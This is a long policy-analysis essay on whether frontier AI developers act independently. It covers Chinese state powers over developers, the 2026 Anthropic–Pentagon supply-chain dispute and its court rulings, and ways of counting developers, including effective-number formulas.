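The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and a developer without registration cannot legally serve the mass market in China. The regulator can also use delays for other purposes. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that it had held up AI features Apple was developing with Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States.

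Registration affects common origin as well as control. Every public Chinese chatbot must pass much the same political examination, so a second Chinese model adds almost no independent evidence about Taiwan or the events of 1989. The examination should make little difference to answers about a drug's side effects. The rules exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so the regulator has much less say over what a developer trains than over what it sells in China.

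In September 2026 the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude. The news site Gizmodo reported this, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg coverage. The investigation is some evidence that Beijing did not organise the alleged distillation of American models, although one agency could punish conduct that another had encouraged.

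On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and from AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Exporting the other listed technologies would require permission. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that API access would remain unrestricted, but the controls would apply to running a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad.

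The draft is not yet law, but a separate rule requiring advance registration took effect on the day the ministries published it, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. It also said that companies could go on selling "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) argues that the approval mostly changed who decides, since foreigners were already using DeepSeek.

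So far the new system has visibly let models through, but it could still matter a great deal. A hospital abroad that has downloaded Kimi's weights can keep using them whatever happens to Moonshot, but it can get the next version only if Moonshot is free to publish it. If officials told every Chinese developer to stop publishing models, foreigners would lose several sources of new open models at once.

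China's intelligence and security laws give the state its broadest powers over developers, and these powers are the hardest to assess. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law add duties to give the security agencies technical help and data. These statutes also require the agencies to respect lawful rights, so a company might object that a request goes beyond the law, but it would have to persuade party-led courts.

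In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services. The official did not publish evidence of a legal demand, and a company that wanted government business could have helped without one. There seems to be no public record of Chinese agencies using these laws to make an AI developer hand over or alter a model, but because such demands can be secret, this is weak evidence that the agencies have held back. The existence of such a law cannot by itself make a country's developers one actor, because the Chinese laws cover all seven developers equally and many other governments, including the American one, can also demand help from companies in secret.

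### Staff, foreign deals and chips

Officials have used their power over individuals to restrict foreign travel by AI developers' staff. Since the start of 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel abroad, Bloomberg reported. In September, agencies began telling some executives that their spouses and children would need it too, even for short trips. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026). New regulations that took effect in September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

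A travel rule weakens employees' threat to leave, even though it doesn't dictate what they train. That threat let OpenAI's staff overrule their board in 2023. A DeepSeek researcher who objected to a government project could still move to ByteDance, but ByteDance might have orders to work on the same project, and the researcher may be unable to join a foreign employer. An executive whose children need a permit for a holiday also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with officials.

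The government has also blocked at least one large foreign deal. Beijing made Meta unwind its purchase, for about $2 billion, of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that builds AI agents. Manus built its agents on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer, but any founder considering a sale to an American company will have noticed. Officials can also influence a company without a formal order. They control whether Moonshot can list, and its search for state-backed shareholders suggests that it is changing its ownership to please them.

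Guidance about chips is the best-documented case of Chinese officials telling several developers to do the same thing. In the summer of 2025, officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. That September, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. ByteDance and Alibaba lost a supplier they wanted to use, and neither objected in public.

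According to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its engineers could not complete a successful training run on them, even with a Huawei team in the office, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials wanted DeepSeek to use Chinese chips and to have an excellent model, and DeepSeek put the model first when it could not do both.

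Companies were still paying high prices for Nvidia hardware a year later. The Information reported that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round. That was more than five times the price in most other countries, and it was one reason DeepSeek doubled the amount it was raising. American export restrictions explain much of the price, but such a market could hardly have existed openly if Beijing's preference for domestic chips had amounted to a firm, general ban on foreign ones.

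Domestic chips also create dependence. Huawei designs them and supplies them to developers whose models compete with its own, much as Google does with Anthropic. SMIC, the state-owned manufacturer that makes many of Huawei's AI chips, is also one of DeepSeek's new investors. As more of these developers replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, a single decision about SMIC's output could slow more of them down.

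### The ruling on Chinese nuclear companies

Nobody has ruled on whether China's AI developers decide independently of the state. The closest precedent is a nuclear power case, the European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016). In October 2015 CGN, a state-owned Chinese nuclear company, agreed to join the French electricity company EDF in developing three British power stations, at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell. The Commission had to decide whether CGN and China's other state energy companies counted as one actor, because it could review the deal only if each side had EU sales above €250 million. CGN alone had less, but the group would easily pass.

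The owner of most of CGN was SASAC, the commission that holds the central government's shares in state companies. The Commission's test of whether two state companies are separate has two parts:

1. Can the company decide its strategy, business plan and budget without the state?
2. Could the state coordinate the companies' commercial behaviour, by imposing coordination or by making it easier?

On the second part, the Commission had previously looked at whether companies shared directors and whether anything stopped them from exchanging commercial secrets.

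CGN argued that it was independent. A 2008 Chinese law tells government bodies not to intervene in the lawful business of state companies. CGN also said that SASAC could remove its appointees to CGN's board only for misconduct, that CGN and SASAC shared no directors, and that an internal policy forbade passing confidential information to other state companies.

The Commission found the principle of non-intervention too broad to outweigh the specific powers in the same law and related rules. SASAC appointed and removed senior managers, assessed them every year and decided their rewards and punishments. State companies had to send it their annual investment plans and report any project they added later. SASAC could use those powers without shared directors.

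The Commission cited actual conduct as evidence of coordination. CGN and another state nuclear company had formed an industry alliance in 2014, which the World Nuclear Association described as "directed by the [Chinese] government to achieve some synergy". The alliance was meant partly to end "detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets". The two companies later agreed to form a joint venture to sell a reactor they had developed together. The Commission therefore added up the sales of all the energy companies that SASAC controlled.

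Adrian Emch, a competition lawyer, told the journalist Michelle Price that this was the first time the Commission had treated SASAC as in effect the parent of a Chinese state company. The ruling covered only energy and left open whether companies owned by local governments belonged to the same group. Once it had established that it could review the deal, the Commission also left open which Chinese companies to group together when judging the effect on competition. It cleared the deal because it saw no problem either way. Fountoukakos and Puech-Baron, in *Chinese SOEs and protectionism in merger control*, conclude that the decision leaves many questions unanswered and so preserves the Commission's discretion.

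Private AI developers get a different result on the first part of the test. SASAC does not appoint Liang Wenfeng, set his pay or receive DeepSeek's annual investment plan. Founders and managers make those decisions at the other private developers too, though Huawei is the main doubtful case because of its formal ownership. The state companies that invested in DeepSeek might well count as one actor under the ruling, but they have no votes in the company to combine.

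The second part is much closer to being met. It concerns what the state could do, and officials have already told several developers at once to stop buying the same chip. But the Commission relied on both parts together, and never said whether the ability to coordinate companies would be enough if each wrote its own strategy and budget. If it were enough, the same reasoning could count private competitors as one company in any country whose government can give firm instructions to an industry.

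### Party direction or rivalry

Scholars disagree about how much private ownership matters in China. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that an observer can learn surprisingly little about a large Chinese company from whether it is private or state-owned, because both kinds succeed by staying close to the state, receive its support and carry out its policies. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai go further in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), arguing that since the early years of Xi Jinping's rule the party has come to use small shareholdings, party organisations and political pressure to make private companies serve its security as well as growth.

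The strongest evidence for this view predates the AI boom. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share offering in history. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Neither company publicly resisted. If the government could stop an offering of that size, it could presumably also stop the release of a model.

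In *High Wire* (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang describes a less orderly system. The top leadership cannot watch everything, so agencies and local governments interpret its signals. They usually go easy on technology companies while the leadership wants growth, then overreact when its attitude changes. Companies lobby, delay and look for officials who will protect them. On this account, the party-state exerts real control over the companies in bursts but does not direct them from week to week.

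Local governments have reasons to keep the companies apart. Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, Shenzhen to Tencent and Huawei, and Beijing to Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance. Each city gains tax revenue, jobs and prestige from its own companies. In 2025, Beijing-based Zhipu raised money from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, and some of those investors wanted it to set up business locally. State investors from different cities can therefore make competing demands on a developer. The European Commission did not have to consider this when it left local governments out of its ruling.

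The companies also compete hard. In May 2024, soon after DeepSeek released a new model at a very low price, ByteDance advertised a model priced 99.3% below what it called the industry average. Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% within a week, and Baidu made two of its own free. For the 2026 Lunar New Year, Alibaba budgeted 3 billion yuan to win users for its Qwen app, and Tencent budgeted 1 billion for its own app, Yuanbao. Money spent this way reduces each company's profits and mainly helps its customers.

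The developers' releases also show that they compete. Moonshot and DeepSeek published reasoning models on the same day in January 2025. Nine days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of the country was on holiday, Alibaba released a model and compared it favourably with DeepSeek's. Developers recruit from one another too. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, was leading work on Xiaomi's by November 2025.

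Investors seem to expect the rivalry to continue. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot set out to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in the summer of 2026 and got $3.5 billion after its K3 model impressed investors. That valued the company at US$35 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Investors would have had little reason to pay so much if they thought Beijing would soon merge Moonshot with DeepSeek or decide which of them could have customers.

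None of this refutes the first group of scholars, because a party that wants China to have the best models may want its companies to compete for customers. The party would then be permitting the competition and could stop it. Price cuts are therefore good evidence about ordinary business, but weak evidence about what would happen if the leadership wanted all seven companies to do something they disliked.

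The chip episodes are more informative because officials and companies wanted different things. ByteDance and Alibaba apparently complied with a specific instruction about one product. DeepSeek tried to follow a general preference but gave up on it for training when it didn't work. These cases suggest that officials can forbid a particular purchase more easily than they can make a company succeed. They could probably stop a release in the same way, but an order for seven developers to build one excellent model together would work only if people who are used to competing cooperated willingly.

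### When they would act as one

The seven should count as separate in ordinary commerce. Each has its own managers, budget, customers and models, and Alibaba's and Tencent's stakes in the smaller ones only partly align their interests. A business that keeps Qwen as a backup for Kimi has real protection if one of the companies goes bankrupt or suffers a cyberattack, unless both models run on Alibaba's cloud.

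On matters that the leadership makes a priority, it is safer to assume that Chinese developers would move together, at least in stopping something. If Beijing decided that no Chinese company should publish the weights of a model with dangerous cyber skills, having an eighth or ninth Chinese developer would probably not make an exception more likely. This would let China carry out a pause more easily than a country whose developers could hold out, but it would also leave fewer people able to refuse if the leadership wanted AI systems for repression. It is much less clear how far the companies would move together on a long, expensive project.

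郑 reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai and Moonshot in Hong Kong. Their prospectuses should disclose whether any state shareholder has a veto, a board seat or a right to information, and whether the articles of association give the party organisation a role. A veto over research or releases would make a developer's position somewhat more like CGN's.

The companies' responses to an unwelcome instruction would be more informative. Suppose the government discouraged open releases, which Moonshot and DeepSeek use to win developers abroad. If all seven companies stopped within weeks, including those with the most to lose, that would be strong evidence of joint control on that subject. If some released models late, through foreign subsidiaries or under another name, that would favour Zhang's account. Timing alone would not be enough, because rivals often stop giving models away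 at the same time for commercial reasons. The useful cases are those where an instruction comes first and obeying it would cost the companies money.

A transfer of resources would be harder to explain as ordinary business. If DeepSeek's chips, Alibaba's data centres and Zhipu's researchers all began working on one state project, and the companies' own releases slowed, the seven companies would have become close to a single developer, even if their ownership remained separate. The best evidence of independence would be a company that openly refused an order and kept its licence. No such case has appeared so far, but this is weaker evidence against independence than it seems, because a Chinese executive who refused an official would have every reason to do it quietly.

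## The United States government and American developers

In February 2026 Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon's terms, and the American government punished it. Two courts have since examined whether the punishment was legal. No Chinese developer is known to have openly refused Beijing's terms, so there is far better evidence of what Washington can do to a developer than of what Beijing can do.

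### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, worked under such restrictions for two years. During that time the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

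The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to block it, so Anthropic relied on the department to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts. The dispute then moved quickly:

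- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
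- On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal, under two different laws.
- On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that "we are very close here".
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because only a federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under one of the laws.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

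In his written case for the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter its models and its statements to the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

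### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat, and by April they were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, its new model. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the Pentagon was using it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

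The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

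The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The law before the D.C. Circuit, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. The majority therefore thought that the Pentagon faced a risk even if Anthropic had no kill switch and meant well.

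The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Lin found that it would not have gone so far without the public criticism. Lin's account fits the timing and the angry posts better. The government's best reply is that Amodei had argued for AI safety for years and suffered nothing until Anthropic refused the term. Both explanations have much the same implication for whether a developer can refuse the government, because under either one Anthropic suffered for not doing as the government wished.

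Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had defended the Pentagon after Lin's decision. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to drop a supplier.

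Together, the two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded. Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work on them. MeriTalk described much the same division in April, when both courts had made only preliminary decisions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive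 in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

### What other developers did

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", so OpenAI may have won some protection. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract.

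Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As a negotiator, he had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but OpenAI's speed suggests he was largely right.

Some employees of other developers sided with Anthropic, though this did not stop OpenAI's deal. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

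The episode suggests that having more independent developers does not always make refusal more likely to work. Suppose that each of five developers has an 80% chance of refusing a particular military use, and that they decide separately. The chance that at least one refuses is almost 100%, but the chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. If the government needs just one willing supplier, it is more likely to find one among five developers than if there were only one. Independence protects people better where the government already relies on several developers' models at once and would need all of them to cooperate. Davidson recommends this arrangement for critical systems.

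Anthropic's refusal still deprived the Pentagon of access to a model that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities", and the public learned what the Pentagon had asked for.

### Powers used and powers held

In this dispute, the government cut Anthropic off from customers but never forced it to provide Claude for autonomous weapons. The government also has several broader powers over the industry that it has barely used on developers.

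| Power | Uses | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | "Any lawful use" terms in Pentagon contracts | Demand the same terms for civilian agencies |
| Supply-chain law | Excluding Anthropic from Pentagon systems | Exclude other developers that enforce limits |
| Defense Production Act | Reports on large training runs, under a 2023 order that Trump revoked in 2025 | Compel a developer to put government orders first |
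| Export controls | Limits on chip sales to China since 2022 | Require licences to send model weights abroad |
| Shareholdings | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel since 2025 | Take stakes or special rights in developers |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the government command developers. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be imprisoned for up to a year.

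The Act works best for things a company already sells. Nobody has tested whether it could make a developer retrain a model or give up its usage policy. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order when the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions were such terms. But the department can direct a company to accept an order anyway, and a court would then have to decide how far the Act goes.

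Export controls could affect model releases as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The government could revive it without the exemption and try to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights, since anyone abroad could download them. The developer would probably object that publication is protected speech.

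The Intel stake gives the U.S. government little control, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The golden share that the government took in U.S. Steel in 2025 is more like China's golden shares, and it lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Neither company trains frontier models, but these deals make a similar arrangement with an AI developer easier to imagine.

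### What it costs to refuse

A developer in the United States can refuse the government publicly. Amodei published his refusal, explained it to newspapers and then sued the government. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba gave up their Nvidia chip without complaining publicly.

The difference is smaller for secret orders. In 2007 Yahoo resisted a secret American demand for its users' communications. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and a court that sits in secret rejected its objections. The documents became public only in 2014. An AI developer could receive a similar demand now, and outsiders might not hear of it for years. The published record therefore probably makes American developers look freer than they are, although Yahoo could at least argue its case before a judge who did not work for the president.

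American courts can also reverse an order, as Lin did. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) noted that her ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way. A Chinese company would have to persuade courts led by the party. Still, the American protection is slower and less complete than the existence of judicial review suggests, since no court had suspended the second designation nine months after it was issued.

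At first, refusing looked likely to cost Anthropic heavily. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its defence-related revenue by half or more. Over a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help while agencies phased Claude out.

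Anthropic withstood its dispute with the government financially. The injunction limited the damage, the company's revenue kept growing, and its share offering went ahead eight weeks after it lost in the D.C. Circuit, whereas Chinese regulators had stopped Ant's offering. A smaller American developer, or one that depended on military contracts, might not have survived long enough to benefit from Lin's ruling.

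### Whether an emergency would join them

A war or a severe AI accident could quickly bring American developers under common direction. The president could issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act without a new law. The D.C. Circuit has shown that it gives the Pentagon more latitude during a conflict, and its reading of the 2018 law lets the Secretary penalise a supplier that has acted in good faith. Officials could also pressure a few cloud companies instead of each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so orders to those three could disrupt most of the industry's work.

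How quickly a court acts matters most here. Lin took 27 days to act, which is fast for a judge, but a government that wanted a model for one operation could have finished with it by then. Companies usually obey before they sue, particularly if their executives face prison.

The opposing argument is that American power is too divided to keep developers joined for long. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later. No statute authorized Truman's order, so a president using the Defense Production Act would be in a stronger position. But Congress has to renew that Act's main powers every few years and could let them lapse. The executive branch doesn't always act as one either. Within weeks of the designation, news outlets reported that the National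 Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos.

Each argument seems right over a different period. For a few weeks, the government could probably make several American developers keep supplying models they already have, or stop them from releasing new ones. Anyone relying on the developers to refuse during those weeks should count them as close to a single developer. Over a year or more, lawsuits, Congress and the developers' staff would have time to affect the outcome. An order under the Defense Production Act cannot stop a researcher from resigning, and American researchers, unlike some Chinese researchers, do not need permission to take a job abroad.

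## How the number changes with the test

Washington might get five American developers to act together for a few weeks. They would then count as one developer under a test of whether they act separately, but a business comparing prices would still find five sellers. Both counts are correct for their purposes. Keeping the same list of developers and changing only the test shows how much the number changes.

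### Nine developers to count

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models available in June 2025, scores 147.1. A developer was therefore roughly within a year of the frontier if it had released a higher-scoring model by the end of June 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all pass this test. SpaceX owns xAI, so Grok counts as SpaceX's model. ByteDance is a plausible tenth, and including it would raise most of the counts by one.

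SpaceX's place is the least secure. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, while OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model at about 161. Grok's error range was 146.2 to 155.3, so the model may have been no better than o3.

A different cut-off can change the count more than any merger would. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the number of developers scoring at least 51 on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks, with no changes in ownership. In October it released a harder version, on which Anthropic scored 58, OpenAI 57, Google 50, Moonshot 46, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 32 each. A cut-off of 50 on that version leaves three developers, all American.

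The cut-off also affects how many governments the developers answer to. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a three-month rule would have excluded every Chinese developer over that period. A looser rule might admit the French company Mistral, whose Large 4 model scores 26 on the October index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. If it did, developers would answer to one government under the three-month rule, two under the one-year rule and three under the looser one.

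### Seven counts of the same list

The numbers here come from applying the rules in the second column to what was publicly known in autumn 2026. They don't measure how the companies behave, and anyone who uses a different rule will get a different number.

| Test | Two developers merge if | Number | Who merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | One owns the other outright | 9 | Nobody |
| Legal control | The same person or company holds most of the votes, or appoints most of the directors, in both | 9 | Nobody |
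| Material influence | One could affect the other's policy, by the UK standard | 8 (7 to 9) | Alibaba and Moonshot, perhaps also Google and Anthropic |
| A rival's compute | One supplies at least a tenth of the other's rented capacity | 7 | Google, Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Shared large investor | One investor owns at least 1% of both, or one developer owns at least 1% of the other (ignoring index funds) | 4 (or 3) | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the four Chinese developers |
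| Common origin | Anthropic or a US agency has accused one of distilling the other's models | 4 (or 2) | Anthropic, OpenAI and the four Chinese developers |
| Common government | The same government can give both orders | 2 | The five American developers; the four Chinese ones |

The count for material influence is uncertain because it depends on how many votes Alibaba still has in Moonshot after several rounds of dilution, and on whether Google's supply contract with Anthropic gives it enough influence without votes. The count for compute is a maximum, because companies keep most of their cloud contracts private. OpenAI also runs services on Google's cloud, and if Google supplies a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, the count falls to six.

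Under the investor test, the American group forms because Amazon owns parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. SpaceX joins them if Google has kept the shares it bought in 2015. Tencent and Alibaba connect the Chinese developers if their stakes in Moonshot and Z.ai are each above 1%. Under the common-origin test, only Meta would be separate from the rest if we also counted the US agencies' accusations that Gemini and Grok were targets of distillation.

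### Chains between developers with no direct tie

Google and SpaceX are in the same group in the compute row because both supply Anthropic, although neither is known to rent from the other. The rule groups all developers connected through a chain of ties. In the same way, Anthropic and OpenAI share a "common origin" only because DeepSeek allegedly learned from both, which is a poor reason to think Claude and GPT make the same mistakes.

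Chains grow quickly as the threshold falls. If index funds count as shared investors, they connect Meta to Google. Global funds also buy Alibaba's shares, which trade in New York and Hong Kong, so all nine developers could end up in one group. Counting every kind of tie gives the same result even without index funds, because governments link the developers within each country and the distillation accusations link the two groups. A count of one reached this way mainly shows that the threshold was too low to be useful.

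A buyer can avoid the problem by asking how many developers it could choose with no direct tie between any two. For compute the answer is eight, compared with seven under the chain rule, because leaving out Anthropic removes both ties. This count suits a hospital choosing suppliers, while the chain rule suits someone worried about trouble spreading from one company to the next, as it might in a debt crisis.

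### An effective number

All of these counts treat a tie as either present or absent. Ecologists have a better method, because they have long had to decide how diverse a forest is when some of its species are nearly alike. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complained that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. They proposed a family of measures that allow for similarity. Applied to developers, one of them is:

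effective number = 1 ÷ Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼzᵢⱼ

pᵢ is developer i's share of whatever is being counted, such as revenue or users, and the shares add up to 1. The tie zᵢⱼ runs from 0 for developers with nothing in common to 1 for developers that are in effect the same, so each developer has a tie of 1 with itself. For two users picked at random, the double sum is the average tie between their developers.

Four equal developers with no ties each have a share of 0.25. The sum has four terms of 0.25 × 0.25 × 1, which add up to 0.25, so the effective number is 4. If the four form two pairs, each with a tie of 0.5, then each pair adds two terms of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5, one in each direction, and the sum rises to 0.375. The effective number falls to about 2.7, which means the industry is about as diverse as one with 2.7 equal and wholly separate developers.

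The modified index for common ownership has the same form, with the weight a company puts on a rival's profit as the tie. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives an effective number of competitors. Two equal companies that share a large investor, with a modified index of about 5,680, count as 1.76 competitors. Five equal developers, including Google with its stake in Anthropic, count as 4.87, so customers lose very little of that competition through financial interest alone.

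Unequal size usually lowers the effective number much more than ties do. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If we assume for simplicity that revenue is split equally within each group, the effective number for these eight companies is 2.4, even with no ties.

Leinster and Cobbold's family of measures has a setting, q, that determines how much weight small species get, and they recommend plotting the result for every value of q. With no ties between them, the eight companies count as 8 when q is 0, because size is then irrelevant. They count as 2.4 when q is 2, which is the formula above, and as 2.2 when q is infinite and only the largest share matters. A customer today might care most about the lower figures. The higher one is more relevant to someone who wants a small developer to be ready to expand if a large one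 fails.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX for machines, and SpaceX depends on Anthropic for income. The formula adds the two directions of a tie like this together, so the result doesn't show which company depends more on the other, even when the tie runs mainly one way.

### What several similar opinions are worth

A simpler formula suits people who want several models' judgements. If N models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, together they are worth:

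N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent models. Six models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5. This is the effective number again, in the special case where all shares are equal and all ties are r.

Suppose a company asks six models to forecast next year's sales and takes the average. Each forecast is typically off by 10%. If the errors were unrelated, the average would typically be off by about 4%. If they had a correlation of 0.6, it would be off by about 8%. Adding more models would barely help, because even an infinite number would be only as accurate as about 1.7 models with unrelated errors (1 ÷ 0.6).

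Finding the right r is difficult. The 60% rate of shared wrong answers in the study of more than 350 language models is not a correlation, and it leaves out questions that only one model got wrong. The formula describes averages of numerical estimates, so it is less suitable for a hospital that wants a second model to catch a dangerous error. The hospital needs to know how often both models miss the same error, and it would do better to measure that directly on its own cases.

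### Whether these numbers mean anything

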